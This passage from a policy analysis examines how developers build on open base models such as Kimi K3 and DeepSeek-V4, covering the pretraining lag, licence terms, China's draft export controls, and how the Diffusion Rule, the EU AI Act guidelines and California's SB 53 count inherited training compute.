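Thomson shows how much the last term varies between fields. Its starting model was about level with the best models of November 2025, and the added training barely improved it on most general tests, so the finished model was at least eight months behind the frontier in those areas. In law it matched Claude Opus 4.8, which came out at the end of May 2026, so the added training was worth about six months. A developer can therefore stay near the frontier in its own field with a four-month-old base, but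 staying near it in general requires a gain that large in every field.

The base's maker also keeps releasing new models. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January, K2.6 in April, K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in November. K2.6 scores 3.4 points higher than K2.5 on the ECI. It was already out when Cursor released Composer 2.5, which still used K2.5. Switching would have meant repeating much of the training, although Cursor could have kept its data, tasks and software. A developer that spends heavily on one base has a reason to stay with it after better ones appear, while one that spends little, as Thomson Reuters did on its final run, can switch more easily.

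### Whether frontier pretraining is pulling away

Leading laboratories rarely publish how well their base models predict text, but OpenAI did so in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that progress in this kind of prediction drives most other progress in AI, and that laboratories should use it as a basis for shared safety standards. OpenAI's measure is log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each correct token. Lower values are better.

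According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the three models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's log-perplexity figures for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

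During the slow period, the leader's own bases barely improved, so a developer reusing an old base could catch up by copying the leader's post-training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little in perplexity (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Yet their ECI scores in Epoch AI's data are 126 and 154, so most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training. Similarly, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026).

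If the faster rate continues, an old base becomes a much bigger handicap. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about 0.08. A base took 3.6 years to fall that far behind OpenAI's newest one at the old rate, but takes six months at the new rate. A developer could still post-train its old base as well as anyone, but OpenAI would be applying similar methods to a better model. This makes the eight-month lag that Ryan Greenblatt estimated for K3's pretraining more worrying than it would have been in 2025.

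There are good reasons to doubt that the rate will continue, or that it means quite so much:

- The break may be OpenAI catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once in the model codenamed Spud, around March 2026. On this reading, progress should slow down once OpenAI has used up the backlog.
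- The test may be misleading. It uses a small amount of text from OpenAI's own codebase, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could affect the comparison between them.
- The ECI shows no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. A better predictor of the next token may not be equally better at a long piece of reasoning.

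gw's explanation seems the most likely to me, because it fits what was already known about OpenAI reusing GPT-4o's base for so long. It would make the sevenfold figure a poor forecast. But it wouldn't remove the lead that OpenAI has already gained, and OpenAI has a still better model in-house.

The data also cover only OpenAI's models, so they don't show where open bases stand. Kimi's lag at release fell from 95 days for K3 to 64 for K3.1 Pro while OpenAI's pretraining was speeding up. So far, the acceleration hasn't left open models further behind on Raschka's measure. That could change in 2027, when Pachocki thinks a burst of new pretraining methods is possible. If AI systems inside a few companies discover those methods and the companies don't publish them, the makers of open bases will find them harder to copy than the methods of 2023 to 2025.

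Safety commitments could instead help open bases catch up. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's proposal that each laboratory agree not to pass certain limits, based on loss and other measurements, until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Makers of open bases that didn't join would have time to catch up in pretraining. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, and Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that limits on pretraining would push laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning. The leaders would then compete more on post-training compute, which an open base does not supply.

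### Stricter licences

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under a modified MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. The main extra condition required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2.5". K3 has a similar naming condition and a more important new one, which requires a business that hosts the model for others and makes more than $20 million a year to have a separate agreement with Moonshot.

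Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, compares the terms of other leading models:

| Model | Main terms |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's models, GLM-5.2 | MIT, with almost no conditions |
| Qwen's open models, gpt-oss, Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0, with almost no conditions |
| GLM-5.3 | Security review for users above a $10 billion threshold |
| MiniMax M3 | Separate agreement above $20 million a year; limits on use |
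| Meta's Muse Spark Open | Separate agreement for hosting services above $20 million; "Built with Muse" label; limits on use |

The terms for the two Chinese model families at the front of the field both became stricter within months, Kimi's between K2.5 and K3 and GLM's between 5.2 in June and 5.3 in August. For Gemma 4, by contrast, Google dropped the terms it had used for the first three generations, which allowed it to restrict use remotely.

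Few developers short of chips will reach these thresholds. The hosting condition may still affect them, because small firms often rent computing from large hosts. Cursor, for example, used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks. A host that has to pay Moonshot will probably pass on the cost, or it may not offer the model at all. It is also unclear how the condition applies to a heavily retrained version of K3, and Lambert notes that many of these terms haven't been tested in court. A developer that wants to avoid these terms can start from DeepSeek-V4, which has an MIT license.

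### Closed flagships and missing base checkpoints

Meta was the main source of open base models in 2023 and 2024, but in April 2026 it offered Muse Spark only as an online service. Some months later it published weights again, as Muse Spark Open. Meta reversed its policy twice in less than a year, so a developer planning a product for several years can't count on any one company to keep publishing weights.

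Alibaba has moved towards closed releases more gradually. It has kept its "Max" models closed since at least Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025, while publishing strong smaller ones. In 2026 it also kept a model from the lower "Plus" tier closed. Epoch AI's data list Qwen 3.5 Plus, from February, as a hosted version of the open 397-billion-parameter model, but Qwen 3.6 Plus, from the end of March, as available only through Alibaba's interface. Qwen 3.6 Plus scores 3 points higher than 3.5 Plus on the ECI. Thomson Reuters built on the open 397B model, but other developers can't do the same with its successor because they can't download the weights.

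One of the reasons Lambert lists for publishing weights is commercial. A company may want models to be cheap and widely available because they complement the product it sells. That reason disappears when the company wants to sell the model itself. Moonshot's hosting condition looks like a compromise, since it lets most people use K3 freely but charges companies that would compete with Moonshot's own service.

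Some open releases also leave out the base checkpoint. OpenAI released gpt-oss only in post-trained form. Moonshot published a base for Kimi K2 but only the post-trained version of K2.5, and it isn't clear that K3 has a public base. DeepSeek did publish base weights for both V4 models, as Z.ai had for GLM-4.5-Air.

Having to start from a post-trained model is more of an inconvenience than a barrier. Cursor and Thomson Reuters both got their results from models that someone else had already post-trained. But a developer that does a lot of continued pretraining on such a model will probably damage some of its trained behaviour and have to rebuild it. The developer also can't easily tell how good the underlying pretraining is, because post-training changes how a model predicts ordinary text. This makes the lag in pretraining harder to measure, and that lag may be becoming more important.

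### China's draft controls

Most of the best open base models come from China, so Beijing could restrict the supply. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The draft would also let foreigners use restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

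DeepSeek-V4 and K3 would therefore stay available under the draft. The maker of a future model that used a listed technology would need a licence to publish the weights, and officials could delay or refuse that licence even under a simplified procedure. Chinese companies would still have an easy alternative, because the exemption for online access would let them sell the model abroad as a closed service.

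The commerce ministry says most AI technology will stay freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days after the draft came out, so the draft hasn't stopped leading releases. Whether the first major model after the final list is released openly will be better evidence.

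### American open bases

Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, is the best general choice for a developer that can't or won't use Chinese weights. By Raschka's measure, it is about level with Claude Fable 5 and was 175 days behind the frontier at release, nearly three times K3.1 Pro's lag. With four months added for post-training, a model built on Ergo would be about ten months behind in any area that post-training didn't improve. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active, so a developer with only a few dozen chips would need a smaller model.

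Several smaller American models are available, but they are weaker or older. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B, released in August 2025, scored 141 on the ECI, while GPT-5, released two days later, scored 150. Companies that sell closed models have little reason to give away equally capable ones. Nvidia's Nemotron models and the Allen Institute's fully documented Olmo 3 are better suited to developers who need to know what went into a model than to those who want the highest scores.

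Three months is not a large difference, and Ergo shows that an American company is willing to publish a model of this size. But Raschka's figures include only one American model at that level, and Amazon does not have a long record of releasing such models.

### If the releases stopped

People who think reuse removes most of the barrier reply that nobody can take back weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. They are right, and the legal permission is often just as durable, since Apache 2.0 describes its copyright grant as irrevocable. Custom licences can be less secure. Google's terms for the early Gemma models reserved a right to restrict their use, even though Google could not have deleted everyone's copies.

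Existing weights would lose value slowly. An ECI gap of 8 points and a lag of six months, on Epoch AI's stricter test, imply that the frontier rises about 16 points a year. A developer that never got another base would fall behind by that much each year, less whatever its own training added. Training can add a lot, judging by the 28 points between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But OpenAI had a huge amount of compute for post-training, and much of that gain came from teaching models to reason at length, which today's open models already do.

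Developers could also pretrain replacements, as Motif did for about $15 million in compute, so the supply would not end completely. Rebuilding the strongest current bases would be difficult without full data recipes, and Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases included one. A firm that reviews contracts could probably keep using K3.1 Pro or V4-Pro for years and improve the model with its own data, but a firm that wants to stay within a few months of the best general models would notice the loss within a release or two.

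## How export controls and compute thresholds count inherited pretraining

Governments that use training compute to decide which models to regulate must also decide whether to count compute used by someone else. Rules written in the United States, the European Union and California all count the compute used to train the base model in some way. This rarely matters for developers short of chips, because their models stay below the main thresholds even with the base included. Export controls on chips, by contrast, apply regardless of what the buyer trains, and developers can legally weaken their effect by reusing weights.

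### The American rule on exporting weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. The rule extended the licensing of advanced chips to the whole world and, for the first time, required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. The department announced on 13 May that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply. The rule is still useful as a detailed official attempt to decide how inherited compute should count.

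The rule's compute total covered pretraining and all later training, so it included the compute behind a downloaded base. But the rule exempted published weights, as well as closed models derived from them unless the added training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of a reference amount, whichever was higher. (The introduction to the rule gives 2 × 10²⁵, but the regulation itself gives 2.5 × 10²⁵.) The wording leaves unclear whether the reference amount is the model's own total or the compute needed to match the best published model.

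Suppose a published base took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, far more than any open base discussed here:

- A developer that adds 2 × 10²⁵ has a model with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. It could export the closed weights freely, while a developer that trained from scratch with the same total would need a licence.
- A developer that adds 4 × 10²⁵ would need a licence, whichever way the reference amount is read.

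The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that people need to fine-tune open models for beneficial uses, and described the allowance as "a relatively small amount of additional computational operations". But 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is more compute than Cursor added to make Composer 2, even on the higher estimate, and would cost about $56 million at 25 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour.

The rule also covered distillation. If more than 10 per cent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the compute that generated the data. If that other model's weights were closed, the developer also had to count the compute used to train it. A model that learned mainly from a leading closed model could therefore have had roughly 10²⁷ operations added to its total. But a developer that starts from a pretrained base would rarely reach 10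 per cent. The first round of fine-tuning for INTELLECT-3, for example, used less than 1 per cent as many tokens as the pretraining of its base.

### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. The Commission thinks that beyond that point, the original provider can't reasonably foresee how the risks will change.

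If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead:

- If the original is a model "with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced models, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

This fallback could matter especially for open models, because the Act exempts many providers of free and open-source models from giving technical documentation to the companies that build on them.

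The Act uses a separate count for systemic risk, which it presumes when a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the guidelines, this total includes the compute used to produce any existing weights the developer started from and to generate private synthetic data, even samples the developer discarded. Unlike the Diffusion Rule, the guidelines exclude the compute used to train a teacher model.

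A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, evaluate the new model, manage its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says developers who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

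A third of the original compute is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, a much stronger reasoner, with about 5 per cent as many chip-hours as pretraining had taken. An outside company that had done the same work would have stayed far below the threshold. The Commission calls the test indicative and says each case needs its own assessment, so it could in principle still treat such a company as a provider.

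### California's threshold

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the total includes "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model.

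The law is less clear about who has to comply. Its duties fall on a "frontier developer", defined as someone who trained such a model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written before the law passed, concludes that companies that fine-tune someone else's model have no obligations. A reader replied that the law adds the original training run to the total, so that run should count for the fine-tuner too.

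Lawyers and policy groups haven't settled whether a company that builds on another company's model must count the compute used to train that model toward SB 53's threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the threshold as cumulative but doesn't address this question. The compliance guide in JD Supra's *California SB 53* takes the cautious approach and tells companies to list every model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and estimate the cumulative compute of each.

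The newsletter's reading fits the wording better, because the definition is based on how much compute the person has used. On that reading, the developer that added 4 × 10²⁵ to the invented base would have a frontier model but wouldn't be a frontier developer. Under the European guidelines, the same developer would be a provider with the full duties for systemic risk, because it added compute equal to 44 per cent of the original.

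SB 1047, the vetoed bill that preceded SB 53, was clearer. It had a separate trigger for anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's current definitions, taking into account how easily outsiders can verify whether a model or developer is covered.

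The three texts treat the two kinds of subsidy quite differently:

| What the developer inherits | Diffusion Rule (withdrawn) | EU threshold for systemic risk | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute behind downloaded weights | Counts, but closed models built on published weights are exempt if the added training is small | Counts | Counts for the model, unclear for the developer |
| Compute used to generate private training data | Counts if one model's data accounts for over 10% of training | Counts | Not mentioned |
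| Compute used to train a teacher model | Counts if the teacher is closed and its data accounts for over 10% of training | Does not count | Not mentioned |

### Where INTELLECT-3 and Composer 2 fall

The compute estimates for INTELLECT-3 and Composer 2 are rough, but most of the results don't depend on the exact figures. The Diffusion Rule was dropped before either model came out, so its row shows how it would have applied.

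| | INTELLECT-3 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute behind the base | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 to 5.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Compute added | 1.3 to 5.2 × 10²³ | 0.9 to 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | 1.8 to 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 to 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Added compute relative to the base | 8 to 31% | About 300% |
| Diffusion Rule: licence to export the weights? | No | No |
| EU: does the modifier become a provider? | No | Yes, if it offers the model in the EU |
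| EU: presumed systemic risk? | No | Yes |
| SB 53: frontier model? | No, about 2% of the threshold | No, 12 to 24% of the threshold |

Prime Intellect's 31 per cent is close to the European limit, but it is an upper estimate that includes trial runs and the generation of attempts. For a model without systemic risk, the guidelines count only the compute that directly updates the weights, so the relevant share is lower. If Prime Intellect could not estimate the base's compute, the fallback limit of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP would apply, and even the lower estimate of the compute it added is about four times that. The fallback shouldn't apply, because Z.ai published the number of active parameters and training tokens, from which the base's compute can be estimated.

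To build Composer 2, Cursor added about nine times the compute needed to meet the one-third test. When the Commission wrote the guidelines, eight months before Composer 2 came out, it expected few modifications to meet the test and called it primarily forward-looking.

Inherited compute can also determine whether Composer 2 crosses the European threshold for systemic risk. On the lower estimate, Cursor's own training took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just short of the threshold, and adding the base model's compute pushes the total over it. On the higher estimate, Cursor's training crosses the threshold alone. Cursor could still ask the Commission to reclassify the model by showing that it doesn't match the most advanced models. That argument might be reasonable for a model specialised in software, although Composer 2 came close to the leading models in that field.

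Cursor's larger model with SpaceXAI, at an estimated 2 to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, could be a test case for California's definition. If one team did most of the pretraining and the other did the rest, they might disagree about who had "used" enough compute to meet it. The question probably matters less for them than for two independent companies, since SpaceX now owns Cursor.

### Escaping a legal duty

The claim that reusing open models bypasses controls can mean either that a developer escapes a legal duty or that it gains a capability that limits on chips were meant to deny. The first claim is mostly wrong. Chip controls restrict the sale of hardware, so downloading published weights doesn't evade them. The Bureau of Industry and Security also deliberately exempted open models from the Diffusion Rule because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being.

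Compute thresholds miss strong models built on open bases, but rarely because of how they count inherited compute. Pretraining Kimi K3 took at most about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of California's 10²⁶ threshold. Even if all of that counted, a developer building on K3 could add nearly 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of roughly $180 million, before reaching the threshold. Developers short of compute can't come close to adding that much. Open bases have become efficient enough that these developers stay below 10²⁶ under any method of counting.

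Reuse opens some gaps in these rules. Under the Diffusion Rule, companies in allied countries could buy advanced chips without a licence if they promised, among other things, not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train a controlled model. A customer that started from a published base model could have reached the same capability with much less rented computing power. Another gap is the uncertainty about who must comply with SB 53.

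A developer could also leave its base unnamed, as Cursor did when it launched Composer 2. Regulators can ask for records, but outsiders can't check a model's total training compute if they don't know where the weights came from. In California, a company that wrongly left out the base would risk a fairly small fine. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

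### Gaining capability despite limits on chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security says its October 2022 chip controls aimed to stop certain foreign military and intelligence services from developing advanced AI themselves. It argued in the Diffusion Rule that rivals could not train their own advanced weights without thousands of advanced chips. An open base model removes much of the need for those chips because someone else has already done the pretraining.

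The bureau accepted this in January 2025 partly because no known open model had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and partly because it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. Both points still appear to be true, but Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the best public closed model by only about three months on one index, so low training compute no longer shows that an open model is far behind.

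Defenders of chip controls can reply that a base is only part of what a developer needs:

- Post-training can take a lot of compute. At 25 per cent utilisation, the 512 chips used for INTELLECT-3 would need between two and four and a half years to repeat the training Cursor added to Composer 2.
- Experiments take compute too, and a developer can't download the results of experiments on its own data and tasks.
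- Serving many users takes more chips still. A service running 100 copies of Kimi K3 would probably need about 3,200 H20s.

This is a good reply to the claim that reuse lets a restricted developer match the leaders in general or run a competing service for millions of people. It is weaker if the rival wants one specialised model for a small number of users. An intelligence service sorting intercepted messages doesn't need a model that is also good at tax law, and it may need only a few copies. Thomson Reuters matched a leading model in law with at most 368 chips. The bureau restricted small sales as well as large ones because it concluded that military and intelligence services could benefit from even small quantities of advanced chips.

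However, Thomson Reuters had advantages beyond the number of its chips, and no restricted developer is known to have done the same with an open base model. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none, because a military has little reason to publish its best results. Chip controls probably still prevent a project on Cursor's scale. They are much less likely to prevent a useful specialised model, since a few hundred chips are easier to obtain, or to replace with slower ones, than tens of thousands.

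Even if these rules counted inherited compute more strictly, they wouldn't affect a developer that keeps a specialised model for its own government's use, because it has no reason to export the weights or offer them in Europe or California. Limiting its access to new open bases would mean restricting their publication, and most of the strongest come from Chinese laboratories. The Diffusion Rule claimed authority over closed weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology, but a similar claim over published weights would be very hard to enforce against a laboratory in Beijing.
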